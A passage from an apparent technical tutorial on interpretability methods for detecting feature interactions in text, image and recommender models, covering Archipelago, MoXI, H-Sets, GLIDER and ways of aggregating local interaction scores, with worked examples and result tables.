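For "bad" and "awful" in the earlier example, this is −1 − 1 + 4, the same +2 as before.

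Redundancy can also make comprehensiveness misleading. In the example with four adjectives, removing any two only moves the logit from −4.75 to −4, so the review stays negative. Every pair would fail a test based on label changes, even though the adjectives are the only reason for the prediction. Any single adjective would pass the sufficiency test.

In *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework*, Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein (2024) used label changes to compare three types of explanation, based on single tokens, pairs of tokens and pairs of longer spans. They fine-tuned BERT and BART, a similar language model, on two tasks with two-part inputs, SNLI and FEVER. In FEVER, the model judges whether evidence supports a claim. Span pairs contain more words than token pairs, which would give them an unfair advantage in a removal test. The researchers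 therefore counted the distinct tokens in the top span pairs and masked or kept the same number for the other types.

Two models, two datasets and three scoring techniques gave 12 comparisons. Single tokens were the most comprehensive in seven and token pairs in five. Span pairs were never the most comprehensive, probably because the spans include words the model doesn't need. Token pairs scored with a gradient-based technique mostly did worse than randomly chosen ones.

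For sufficiency, Sun and colleagues rank span pairs first in seven comparisons and single tokens first in three. This ranking is less certain because higher values are better under their formula, but their plot captions say lower is better. On FEVER, both types of pair had trouble beating random selection.

Agreement with human annotations showed the opposite pattern. Pairs of spans and pairs of tokens matched the annotations better than single tokens did, while Shapley-based pairs, which were among the most comprehensive, agreed least at the level of whole interactions. Sun and colleagues conclude that the most faithful explanations may be less plausible to users, which is a good reason not to treat the SST correlations as evidence of faithfulness.

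The study provides less evidence about interaction detectors. It paired only tokens from different parts of the input, so it could not have tested "not" with "good" in the same sentence. Its Shapley-based pair score, Bivariate Shapley, averages each token's effect over sets that contain the other token, but does not subtract the effect when the other token is absent. In an additive model, two tokens that contribute 2 and 3 would get a pair score of 1.25, although their second difference is zero.

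Sun's doctoral thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), reprints the study and adds that removal tests can take away useful context or check only one kind of dependence. Sun treats them as specific diagnostic tests to use alongside others.

*Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) measured comprehensiveness, a removal test, on the sentiment dataset SST-2 and on longer film reviews. Methods based purely on attention weights, which control how much each token draws on the others, did notably worse than the rest. In a preliminary look at a few sentences, these weights correlated only weakly and inconsistently with Shapley interaction values. An analyst therefore can't simply read the interacting pairs off the attention weights.

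The other study, *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026), tested a Llama model on SST-2. Its method, Grad-ELLM, ranks both words of "never boring" among the top 10% of tokens in a positive review, while competing methods tend to highlight isolated words. This makes the explanation easier to read, but high scores for the individual words are not evidence that they interact.

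### Tests with a known interaction

Testing a detector requires examples in which the interacting pair is known in advance. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024), which builds on *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (2023), uses artificial languages to provide them. In one, the first two symbols of every string are identical and the rest are random, so a network that has learned the rule must combine the first two. The researchers trained an LSTM, an older type of language network, and checked how highly each method ranked that pair. A score of 1 means that the method ranked the pair first in every string.

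Archipelago scored 1.00 when the replacement symbols came from strings that break the rule, but only 0.30 with a zero vector and 0.24 with samples from well-formed strings. The network and the rule were the same each time, so the choice of baseline caused the difference. Some competing methods did better with the well-formed samples, so no single baseline was best for every method. An LSTM on an artificial language is very different from BERT on film reviews, but the result makes it risky to trust pairs found only with the underscore.

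Negation is a natural equivalent in sentiment. Recent work on negation mostly studies the inside of models. *Interpreting Negation in GPT-2* (2026) measures how much the output for a target word changes when the context switches from affirmative to negated, and traces most of the effect to layers four to six of a small model. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) combines a benchmark with interventions on the negation signal within models. Comparing outputs with and without "not" gives a single difference, which combines the interaction with the effect of "not" alone. In the "not very good" example, adding "not" to "good" lowers the logit by 4, of which 0.5 is the effect of "not" alone and 3.5 is the interaction.

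Complete sentences can establish a negation interaction without any placeholder, and an analyst can then check whether a detector finds it:

1. Write four versions of a sentence that differ in two words, such as "The film is really good", "not good", "really bad" and "not bad".

2. Record the four logits. Suppose they are 3, −2, −3 and 1. Replacing "really" with "not" lowers the logit by 5 before "good" and raises it by 4 before "bad". The second difference is −2 − 3 − 1 − 3 = −9.

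3. Keep the sentences with a large second difference. The model's own outputs now supply the ground truth, so it doesn't matter how a person would read the sentence.

4. Run the detector on the "not good" version with the usual underscore baseline, and record the rank of "not, good" among all pairs.

5. Add sentences in which "not" has little to do with the sentiment word, such as "The film is not long, and the acting is good". Apply the same four-version check to "not" and "good" there, and keep those with a second difference near zero. A detector that ranks the pair highly in these sentences too is responding to the word "not" rather than to the interaction.

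## Detecting region interactions in image classifiers

Tsang and colleagues ran the same method on photographs. They used ResNet152, which sorts photographs into the 1,000 object classes of ImageNet.

### From a photograph to outlined regions

The steps are the same as for a sentence, except that Quickshift superpixels replace word pieces, zeroed pixels replace underscores, and the top five pairs are used instead of the top three. The output is the logit of the class that ResNet152 predicts for the full photograph. A photograph with 50 regions takes 2,552 queries. The figures outline the groups with positive scores in a different color for each rank.

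On ten random ImageNet photographs, the five pairs merged into one to five groups, 2.4 on average. For a photograph of a Great Dane, all five pairs formed one group of four to six regions, which Tsang and colleagues describe as the dog's eyes. Other groups covered the tip of an obelisk and the face of a snow leopard. A person might also choose these parts, but the outlines don't show the second differences, so a viewer can't tell whether the dog's two eyes reinforce each other or whether either one alone would be enough.

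### The MS COCO test

For a quantitative test, Tsang and colleagues used MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs in which annotators outlined and named the objects. They matched its labels to ImageNet's classes and, for each photograph, explained the class that ResNet152 ranked highest among those in both datasets. A segment counted as a match if its label was that class. They measured AUC with matching segments as the positives instead of interacting pairs. As in the sentiment test, they kept only the top and bottom 10% of each method's scores.

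| Method | Segment AUC |
|---|---|
| ArchAttribute | 0.919 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.786 |
| MAHE | 0.712 |
| Difference | 0.705 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.626 |
| Shapley index | 0.530 |

MAHE is an earlier method from the same group that fits simple models to the outputs on perturbed inputs.

As with the SST phrases, annotators had already drawn the segments, so the test doesn't evaluate ArchDetect. It also favors ArchAttribute again, because ArchAttribute takes the logit for one segment on a black background. Its 0.919 score therefore mostly shows that ResNet152 recognizes cut-out objects. Difference can miss a dog if the picture contains another, because removing either one may hardly lower the logit.

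The two Shapley methods again ran only on pairs, and their scores may not match the label. For example, if ResNet152 can recognize a dog from either half alone, the second difference of the two halves is negative, so the halves rank below two patches of empty wall, which score 0.

The human labels cause the same problem here as in the sentiment test, for example if a classifier recognizes boats by the water around them. Segment size may also contribute to the 0.919, since the object that determines the class is often the largest in the photograph, and a large segment leaves less of the image black. Ranking the segments by area alone would show how much of the score size explains.

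### Runtime

Tsang and colleagues timed the methods on 100 random photographs and 100 random sentences, running them serially on a server with 32 Intel Xeon E5-2640 v2 processors and two Nvidia 1080 Ti graphics cards. They report that their method was faster than the existing ones. Their bar charts have no exact numbers, but the axes reach about 1,500 seconds per image and 400 seconds per sentence.

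The charts are hard to interpret for the two Shapley methods because their running time depends on how many contexts the analyst samples. Integrated gradients and Difference used ArchDetect to find their groups, so their detection time was the same as ArchAttribute's. ArchDetect can also run faster than a serial comparison suggests, because all its queries are known in advance and a graphics card can process them in batches.

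Mehrotra and colleagues, who compared H-Sets with Archipelago, report that Archipelago took 6 to 14 seconds per image on four other networks, while integrated gradients took less than 0.3 seconds.

### The chest X-ray case

Tsang and colleagues also applied their method to COVID-Net, a 2020 network that distinguishes COVID-19 from other pneumonia and from healthy lungs on chest X-rays. They outlined the groups with positive scores in a random selection of test X-rays that COVID-Net classified as COVID-19. These groups tended to fall on the great vessels, the large arteries and veins next to the heart.

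This result can't be checked against a known answer, because nobody knows which parts of the X-ray COVID-Net uses. The great vessels may look different because of the disease or for unrelated reasons, such as the patient's position or the type of X-ray machine.

The baseline could also favor the vessels. On an X-ray, the air-filled lungs are dark and the heart and vessels are bright, so a black baseline changes the vessels far more than the lungs. Repeating the detection with a gray or blurred baseline would test this. Running the detection on X-rays that COVID-Net classifies as normal would also help. If the groups fall on the great vessels there too, the finding has little to do with COVID-19.

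Later work gives reason to doubt the medical explanation. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) found that recent classifiers of this kind relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease. The classifiers looked accurate but failed on X-rays from new hospitals. According to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the team built a model representative of dozens of published ones, varied it slightly to create hundreds more, and tested them on thousands of X-rays. The researchers' department, the Allen School (2021) at the University of Washington, names COVID-Net among the faulty models and adds that multiple hospitals had deployed it, possibly only for research.

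COVID-Net's training data had a similar problem. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that check whether a single image property separates a dataset's COVID-positive X-rays from its negative ones. Sharpness and contrast each separated them in COVIDx, the open dataset that COVID-Net's developers assembled, but neither did in three datasets curated by medical professionals. COVIDx has had several versions, so this study may not have used the one that the 2020 classifier was trained on.

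These results don't show that the great vessels are the shortcut. Sharpness and contrast are properties of the whole image, and a method that switches regions on and off can only show where the network responds, not which property it responds to. A network that has learned to use sharpness might detect it at strong edges, such as the outline of the great vessels. This is a guess, but it is easy to test by sharpening or blurring the whole X-ray and recording the logit. Accuracy on X-rays from another source would not settle the question, because DeGrave and colleagues found that such tests alone can't ensure that a model relies on signs of disease.

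### Adding and removing patches with MoXI

*Identifying Important Group of Pixels using Interactions* (Sumiyasu, Kawamoto and Kera, 2024) proposed MoXI, which builds a group of image patches one patch at a time. The insertion version starts with an empty image and adds the patch that gives the highest output for the correct class. It then repeatedly adds the patch that gives the highest output together with those already chosen, until the model classifies the image correctly. The deletion version starts with the full image and repeatedly removes the patch whose removal lowers the output most, until the classification fails.

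The link to interactions is a short calculation. If S is the group so far, adding patch b changes the output by

v(S ∪ {b}) − v(S) = [v({b}) − v(∅)] + [v(S ∪ {b}) − v(S) − v({b}) + v(∅)]

The first bracket is the effect of b alone. The second bracket is the second difference of b and S, with S treated as one feature and everything else off. A patch that repeats what the visible patches already show has a negative second difference, which lowers its rank. Deletion uses the second difference with everything else on, up to a constant factor. MoXI therefore uses the same two contexts as ArchDetect, everything else off and everything else on, but uses each one separately.

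A made-up task, summing the distinct numbers in a set, shows why the second bracket matters. The set {2, 2, 1} gives 3. Each 2 is worth 2 alone, but together they are worth only 2, so their second difference is −2. A ranking by individual effects picks both 2s first, while MoXI picks a 2 and then the 1. Sumiyasu and colleagues trained a network to apply this rule to images of four handwritten digits. MoXI reached higher accuracy than a version without interactions when two or three of the four digits were visible. They designed every test image to contain its largest digit twice, which favors MoXI as much as possible.

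The ImageNet experiments used a small vision transformer, with 196 patches per image, and 1,000 images that the model classified correctly. With only 4% of each image visible, or about eight patches, the model was right 90% of the time when MoXI chose the patches. Accuracy was 25% with Shapley values estimated from 200 samples, 4% with attention rollout, which builds its map from the network's attention weights, and 2% with Grad-CAM, which uses the network's gradients. With 10% of each image hidden, accuracy fell to 16% when MoXI chose the patches to hide, but only to about 79% with attention rollout and Grad-CAM.

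Much of this advantage comes from MoXI's design, which searches for the patches that raise or lower the output, and the test measures almost the same thing. A fairer test used MoXI's deletion order but added noise or fog to the patches instead of removing them. MoXI's order still reduced accuracy fastest.

The insertion search can also stop too early. With 1,000 classes, the correct class can rank first with a very low probability, and Sumiyasu and colleagues observed that the prediction may change again as more patches appear. They offer an optional minimum confidence setting.

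MoXI needs few queries. On 196 patches, the median search took six steps (1,161 queries) for insertion and ten steps (1,915 queries) for deletion, compared with 38,614 queries for ArchDetect. On an Nvidia RTX 3090, insertion averaged 0.60 seconds per image and deletion 1.34 seconds, compared with 17.9 seconds for the Shapley values. Mehrotra and colleagues measured 10 to 21 seconds for the insertion version on convolutional networks, probably because they did not stop the search at the first correct classification.

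However, MoXI does not detect interactions by itself. In a purely additive model, it would return the group of patches with the largest separate effects, although none of them interact. The analyst can recover the interactions without extra queries because the first insertion step records the model's output for each patch alone. Subtracting a patch's separate effect from its gain when it is later added to the group gives the second difference between the patch and the group.

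The insertion search also has trouble with conjunctions. For the classifier that needs ear, nose and fur, no single patch or pair of patches raises the output, so the first two choices are arbitrary. The deletion search finds one of the three parts at its first step, but the output is then already 0, so the search can't distinguish the other two from irrelevant patches.

### Grouping pixels with H-Sets

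H-Sets (Mehrotra et al., 2026) detects interactions between individual pixels. Segment Anything, a segmentation model from Meta, first divides the photograph into regions. Within a region, H-Sets starts from the pixel with the highest integrated-gradients score and computes the second derivative of the class logit with respect to that pixel and every other pixel. Pixels whose second derivative exceeds the threshold join the set. The search continues from the new pixels until the set reaches its cap, by default 2,000 pixels on ImageNet, and then moves to another region until there are five sets. H-Sets scores each set using gradients along a path from the baseline to the image.

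The threshold applies to the signed value, so a pair with a strongly negative second derivative never counts as an interaction. ReLU networks are piecewise linear, so their second derivatives are zero almost everywhere. Mehrotra and colleagues therefore replace ReLU with a smooth approximation, which means the interactions they find are, strictly speaking, those of a slightly different network.

The comparison used ImageNet and CUB, a dataset of bird photographs. The table gives the faithfulness score described earlier, where higher is better. Integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, another gradient-based method, assign scores only to individual pixels.

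| Data and network | Integrated gradients | DeepLIFT | Archipelago | MoXI | H-Sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, VGG | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.27 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.06 | 0.35 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| CUB, VGG | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| CUB, ResNet | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
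| CUB, DenseNet | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.49 | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| CUB, MobileNet | 0.56 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.59 | 0.60 |

H-Sets beats Archipelago on every network, but DeepLIFT, which doesn't consider interactions, beats H-Sets on two of the ImageNet networks. Archipelago does worse than integrated gradients on five of the eight networks, though it did better in the COCO test. This may be partly because Archipelago gives every pixel in a group the same score, while this measure removes pixels in order of rank.

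Mehrotra and colleagues measured sparsity with the Gini index, which is 1 if a single pixel has all the importance and 0 if every pixel has an equal share. Archipelago scored 0.89 to 0.92 and H-Sets 0.89 to 0.98. Sparsity makes a map easier to read but isn't evidence that the map is right.

A second faithfulness measure is the correlation between the scores of random sets of pixels and the change in the logit when those pixels are set to baseline values. In Mehrotra and colleagues' table, Archipelago scores higher than H-Sets on DenseNet for both datasets, although they write that H-Sets consistently did best. All the correlations lie between −0.04 and 0.25, with standard deviations of 0.10 to 0.43, so most of the differences mean little.

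Each of the three papers uses a measure on which its own method does best, but none of these measures shows whether the reported regions or pixels interact. A test with known interacting pairs, like the artificial languages used for text, would show this.

### How much the segmentation matters

Mehrotra and colleagues reran H-Sets with Quickshift instead of Segment Anything, without any segmentation, and with random starting pixels. The table gives the faithfulness scores:

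| Data and network | Segment Anything | Quickshift | No segmentation | Segment Anything, random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, VGG | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.30 |
| ImageNet, ResNet | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| ImageNet, MobileNet | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| CUB, VGG | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| CUB, ResNet | 0.63 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.49 |
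| CUB, DenseNet | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.52 |
| CUB, MobileNet | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.57 |

The segmentation hardly matters on three of the ImageNet networks. It matters more on ResNet, where H-Sets with Quickshift only ties with Archipelago, and on most of the bird networks. The starting pixel matters more than the segmentation on every network. With random starts, H-Sets does worse than plain integrated gradients on three of the four bird networks. Much of its faithfulness therefore seems to come from integrated gradients, which is used to pick the starting pixels, rather than from the interactions.

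Segmentation affects Archipelago more than H-Sets, because Archipelago's features are the regions themselves, while H-Sets uses regions to guide a search among pixels. Suppose two regions have a second difference of 4, which gives a score of 16 if it is the same in both contexts. If a finer segmentation cuts each region in half and the interaction divides evenly, the result is four pairs, each with a second difference of 1 and a score of 1. A pair elsewhere in the photograph with a second difference of 2 now outranks them all, although the model and the photograph are the same.

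An analyst can check for this by running ArchDetect with a coarse and a fine segmentation, then comparing the outlined areas pixel by pixel, since the regions in the two runs won't match. A fixed number of pairs also covers less of the image when the regions are smaller, so the finer run should keep more than five pairs.

Segmentation could also hide a shortcut by steering the explanation toward recognizable objects. To test this, Mehrotra and colleagues used DecoyMNIST, a set of handwritten digits in which a small patch unrelated to the digit's shape reveals the answer. H-Sets highlighted the patch in the example they show, but they give no scores and no comparison with other methods. The example shows that using Segment Anything doesn't always hide a shortcut. It doesn't test interaction detection, because the patch predicts the answer by itself and a method that scores single pixels could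 also find it.

### What access to gradients adds

The main gain is resolution. ArchDetect would need about 2.5 billion queries to test every pair of pixels in a 224 by 224 photograph, which would take more than nine months at 100 queries a second. With the network's weights, one additional backward pass gives the second derivatives of one pixel with all the others. These derivatives are computed on the original photograph, with nothing blacked out, so the missingness bias that Jain and colleagues found can't create a false pair during detection.

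However, a second derivative describes only tiny changes to the image. Suppose either of two patches is enough to identify a dog, and the output is the smaller of x₁ + x₂ and 1. For the instance (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), the second difference is −1, as for the earlier OR function. But the function is flat at the instance, so the second derivative is 0 and does not reveal the interaction. Mehrotra and colleagues acknowledge that second derivatives can be zero in such flat areas, and therefore use them only to find sets, not to score them. This keeps the problem out of the scores, but the search can still miss interactions.

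H-Sets is also slower than the query methods in most of the reported timings, taking 16 to 46 seconds per image, and it doesn't yet work on vision transformers. MoXI, which needs only model queries, scores just 0.01 to 0.10 lower on faithfulness.

An analyst who has the model's weights can use second derivatives to pick out a few areas of a photograph that may interact. A few queries in ArchDetect's two contexts can then confirm the interactions, as they can for candidates from SPEX.

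## Combining local interactions over many predictions

The detectors described so far explain one sentence or photograph at a time. Developers usually also want to know which interactions matter across a model's predictions, so they need to run a detector on many inputs and combine the results. Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, recommend that engineers use both a global analysis to find the dominant variables and local explanations to examine particular cases, such as failures.

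Local interactions can be combined over many predictions only if each feature means the same thing in every input. The columns of a table do, but region 12 may be an ear in one photograph and sky in the next. In text, an analyst can count how often "not" and "good" interact wherever they occur, but a count for the third and fifth words would be meaningless because those positions hold different words in different texts.

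A global analysis can also average the model's outputs before looking for interactions. Partial dependence, a common method, sets a pair of features to chosen values in every row of a dataset and averages the outputs. The pair interacts if these averages can't be written as a sum of one effect from each feature. The result can differ from what a local detector finds in individual predictions.

### Four cases where local and global answers differ

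Signed interactions can cancel when averaged over many predictions. For example, a sentiment model might have two features, a score of +3 or −3 and a negation flag that reverses its sign. The baseline is a score of 0 with the flag off. For a negated positive review, the output is −3 with both features on, +3 with only the score on and 0 otherwise, so the second difference is −3 − 3 − 0 + 0 = −6. For a negated negative review, it is 3 + 3 − 0 + 0 = +6. If the two kinds of review are equally common, the signed mean is 0, as if the features didn't interact, even though the flag changes every one of these predictions by 6. The mean absolute value is 6.

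Averaging can also hide a strong but rare interaction. A pair with a strength of 6 in 20 of 1,000 predictions and 0 in the rest has a mean of 0.12. It ranks below a pair with a constant strength of 0.5, even though it may decide the outcome of those 20 predictions.

The third case is the product x₁x₂x₃, where each feature is +1 or −1 with equal probability and the baseline is 0. With the third feature at its actual value, the second difference of the other two is x₁x₂x₃, which is +1 or −1 in every prediction. But the partial dependence of features 1 and 2 is the average of x₁x₂ and −x₁x₂, which is 0 for all their values, so there is no pair effect in the averaged prediction.

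Friedman's H-statistic for a single feature does better here. *Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) describes it as the share of the prediction's variance that comes from interactions between that feature and all the others. It equals 1, the maximum, for each feature of the product, but it doesn't identify which other features that feature interacts with.

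In the fourth case, the features interact in the function as a whole but not at the chosen instance. The function max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) returns 0 on all four hybrids of the instance (0.3, 0.3) and a baseline of (0, 0), so the second difference is 0. At (0.8, 0.8) the outputs are 0.6, 0, 0 and 0, so the second difference is 0.6. If both features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, half of all instances show no interaction with this baseline.

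The survey by Tsang and colleagues defines two features as interacting if the square of their mixed second derivative has a positive average over the data. This common global test also misses the interaction in this function, because the derivative is 0 almost everywhere, as in ReLU networks. The test would detect the pairs in the three-feature product. Averaging squared second differences over many instances detects the interactions in both functions.

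### What each summary measures

The table shows four summaries of the same examples. For the three-feature product, the scores are computed with the third feature on. For the last function, the features are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Pair | Signed mean | Mean absolute value | Mean square | Share above 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score and negation flag | 0 | 6 | 36 | 100% |
| Strength 6 in 20 of 1,000 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.72 | 2% |
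| Constant 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 100% |
| Two features of x₁x₂x₃ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 28% |

The mean absolute value is a good default for ranking pairs by their typical strength. The mean square gives more weight to large values, so it ranks the rare pair above the constant one. A pair with a strength of 6 outranks the constant pair by mean square if it interacts in at least 7 of 1,000 predictions, but it must interact in at least 84 to do so by mean absolute value. An analyst looking for rare interactions can also rank pairs by the 99th percentile of their strength, which is 6 for the rare pair.

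ArchDetect's scores are already squares, so averaging them gives a mean square. Taking the square root of each score before averaging gives a summary closer to the mean absolute value.

The signed mean is most useful when compared with the mean absolute value. If the two have the same size, the interaction always pushes the output in the same direction. If the signed mean is much smaller, the direction varies, and the next step is to find out which predictions the interaction raises and which it lowers.

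Local interactions can also be combined by counting how often each feature pair is among the k strongest in a prediction. Because the count uses ranks and ignores size, one extreme prediction can't dominate the result, and predictions with large and small outputs count equally. But a pair's count also depends on how strong the other pairs are. With k = 3, a pair with a constant strength of 0.5 is counted in every prediction if all other pairs are weaker, and in none if three others have a constant strength of 0.6.

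| Question | Summary |
|---|---|
| Which pairs are strongest on the whole? | mean absolute value |
| Which pairs are strong in a few predictions? | mean square or 99th percentile |
| How often does a pair matter noticeably? | share above a cutoff |
| Which pairs will users keep seeing in explanations? | frequency among the top k |
| Does a pair always push the same way? | signed mean next to mean absolute value |
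| When does its direction or strength change? | separate averages for groups of similar instances |

The number of predictions matters as much as how their interactions are summarized. By the same calculation as for random contexts, 149 predictions are needed for a 95% chance of including at least one of the 2% in which the rare pair interacts.

### Counting recurrences in an ad-click model

Tsang, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Feature Interaction Interpretability*, ranked interactions by how often they recur. Their method, GLIDER, explains recommender models, in this case models that predict whether a user will click on an ad. It works in five steps:

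1. Take one record and make 6,000 copies with random features switched off. A categorical feature that is off becomes a vector of zeros, and a numerical one takes its average value.

2. Query the recommender on all the copies.

3. Train a small neural network to predict the outputs from the on/off switches, and use Neural Interaction Detection to read interacting sets of any size from its weights.

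4. Add these sets to a linear model, strongest first, until its predictions stop improving. The sets added so far are the list for this record.

5. Repeat for many records and count how many lists contain each set.

The fourth step avoids one weakness of a fixed k, because a nearly additive prediction can produce an empty list.

Tsang and colleagues applied this to a recommender called AutoInt, using 1,000 validation records from each of two public datasets. Criteo has about 45.8 million records with 39 features, and Avazu has 40.4 million with 23. Each run took less than an hour on a server with 32 processors and two graphics cards. ArchDetect would need 1,562 queries per Criteo record instead of 6,000, but it would directly detect only pairwise interactions.

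The most frequent set appeared in 691 of the 1,000 lists for Criteo and 525 for Avazu. If the detector had picked sets of two or three features at random, a top count above 25 for Criteo or 71 for Avazu would already have been significant at the 5% level. Criteo's features are anonymous, but Avazu's have names:

| Set detected on Avazu | Lists out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| device IP address, hour | 525 |
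| device ID, device IP address, hour | 235 |
| device ID, app | 217 |
| device IP address, device model, hour | 203 |
| site, site domain | 194 |

Tsang and colleagues attribute the top pair to time zones. The hour is recorded in universal time, so the same hour is morning for some IP addresses and night for others. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it.

The counts show that the detector's choices are far from random, but the interactions may not be real, because an error that the zero vectors cause in every record would recur just as reliably. Tsang and colleagues list false positives from unfamiliar perturbed inputs as a problem for future work.

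Counting exact sets also understates how often a pair recurs. Five sets in Avazu's top ten contain both the IP address and the hour, and their counts add up to 1,329. Some records must therefore have produced several of these sets. The pair appears in at least 525 lists, and possibly many more. Counting a pair once per record if any detected set contains it would give the exact number.

The researchers then used the detected sets as new features in recommenders. Each new feature combines the features in one set, such as IP address and hour, and has a separate value for each combination that occurred more than 100 times in a million training records. They added 40 such features for Criteo and 10 for Avazu and retrained five models, including AutoInt itself.

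The table shows AUC on Criteo, the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen clicked ad above a randomly chosen unclicked one. The middle column is a control, the original model with its feature vectors enlarged so that it has about as many parameters as the model with the new features.

| Model | Original | Larger vectors | With detected interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide&Deep | 0.8069 | 0.8072 | 0.8080 |
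| DeepFM | 0.8079 | 0.8080 | 0.8097 |
| Deep&Cross | 0.8076 | 0.8081 | 0.8086 |
| xDeepFM | 0.8084 | 0.8088 | 0.8097 |
| AutoInt | 0.8083 | 0.8087 | 0.8090 |

The gains over the original models range from 0.0007 to 0.0018, and researchers in this field treat 0.001 on Criteo as a worthwhile improvement. The extra parameters explain almost none of the gain for DeepFM, but half of it for Deep&Cross and more than half for AutoInt. On Avazu the change was between −0.0001 and +0.0003, at most about the size of the variation between training runs. A high count therefore doesn't guarantee that an interaction is useful as a new feature, perhaps because the models had already learned it. Adding 40 randomly chosen combinations would show how much of the Criteo gain depends on the detection.

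The same paper has a useful way to handle rare interactions. For a sentiment classifier, the researchers collected pairs of words that the detector had found to interact more than once in SST. For each pair, they took 40 sentences containing both words in the same order from another set of film reviews, and counted the sentences in which the detector found the interaction again. It found "never, fails" in 36, "not, good" in 27 and "not, bad" in 25. Because every sentence contains both words, a pair doesn't get a low count just for being rare. In a model of DNA binding, the detector found the interaction within the known binding sequence CACGTG in 97.3% of the sequence's 187 appearances.

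### Averaged local scores against a global statistic

Oh compared local and global rankings on functions of eight features with known interacting pairs. Precision was the share of true pairs among the top n pairs in a ranking, where n is the number of true pairs. On single predictions of fitted models, Oh's pair score, the second difference in the full context averaged over sampled baselines, reached 0.86 to 0.91. An efficient variant of the Shapley interaction index, k-SII, reached 0.94 to 0.95.

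When scores were averaged over predictions, both methods ranked the true pairs first in every scenario. Errors that differ from one prediction to the next mostly disappear in the average. Friedman's H-statistic for pairs, which uses partial dependence, did as well as both methods on the true functions and on random forests, but its precision fell to 0.54 for boosted trees and 0.15 for a small neural network. This may be partly because it divides a pair's interaction by the variance of the pair's own joint effect. For two features that a model hardly uses, both numbers are close to zero, so a small fitting error can produce a large ratio.

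This result favors averaging local scores, but the benchmark was an easy test of averaging. Oh used 20 predictions per run, and none of the functions had an interaction as rare as 2%. The features in the three-way product were between 0 and 1, so the product never changed sign and its pairwise interactions still appeared in the partial dependence.

Running a pair detector on hundreds of predictions can take a lot of computation, so Oh tested a shortcut. It measures the second difference between each feature and all the others treated as one block, then tests pairs only among the 12 features with the largest average values. With 10 to 200 features, this screen always kept all ten interacting features. At 50 features, it cut the time per prediction from 41 seconds to 4 and found as many true pairs as the full search.

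### Splitting the data where local effects differ

When an interaction's direction or strength varies between predictions, a single average describes few of them well. Herbinger and colleagues call this aggregation bias. In a model of bicycle rentals, the hour of the day affects the prediction differently on working days than on other days, and the average over all days doesn't show the difference.

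Their method, GADGET, looks for regions of the data in which a feature has nearly the same effect in every record. With partial dependence, the analyst draws a curve of the predictions for each record by varying the hour and keeping everything else fixed. If the hour doesn't interact with anything, all the curves have the same shape and differ only in height. Any spread that remains after removing the differences in height therefore comes from interactions. GADGET searches for the split of the data that reduces this spread most, such as working days versus other days, and repeats the search within each part.

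These curves are closely related to second differences. If we take the change in one record's prediction between two hours and subtract the same change for a second record, we get the second difference of the hour and all the other features together, with the second record supplying the baseline values of those other features. Splitting the data therefore groups records that have small second differences between them.

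An earlier method, REPID, searches for separate regions for each feature, which makes the results hard to combine. GADGET finds one set of regions for several features and also works with Shapley values. Other researchers cluster the curves by shape and then describe the clusters with a decision tree. Herbinger and colleagues report that such clustering can produce misleading interpretations.

For the negation flag, splitting on the sign of the sentiment score gives two easily described groups, with second differences of −6 and +6. The three-feature product is harder to split because the effect of x₁ has slope x₂x₃, so splitting on x₂ or x₃ alone leaves half the slopes in each part at +1 and half at −1. A method that keeps a split only if it immediately reduces the spread would reject either split, although splitting on both features removes the spread completely.

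A search over many features will also find some splits that reduce the spread by chance. A simple way to guard against this is to measure the reduction on records that the search didn't use.

### Baselines that change between predictions

The score of a pair can vary between predictions because the model treats them differently, or because the baseline does. Consider an invented insurance model in which smoking adds 10,000 dollars to the predicted charges of people with a body-mass index (BMI) below 30 and 30,000 dollars to those of people above it, and BMI has no effect on nonsmokers. The second difference of smoking and BMI depends on the baseline:

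| Baseline | Smoker, low BMI | Smoker, high BMI | Signed mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| nonsmoker, low BMI | 0 | +20,000 | +10,000 |
| nonsmoker, high BMI | −20,000 | 0 | −10,000 |
| average over both | −10,000 | +10,000 | 0 |
| nonsmoker, same BMI group | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The model is the same in every row, and smoking raises the predicted charges of both groups. The last row shows the result of splitting the data at a BMI of 30 and choosing each baseline from the same region. No interaction remains within either region because the split now captures it. An analyst who reports "no interaction within regions" therefore has to state the split and show how the effect of smoking differs between the regions.

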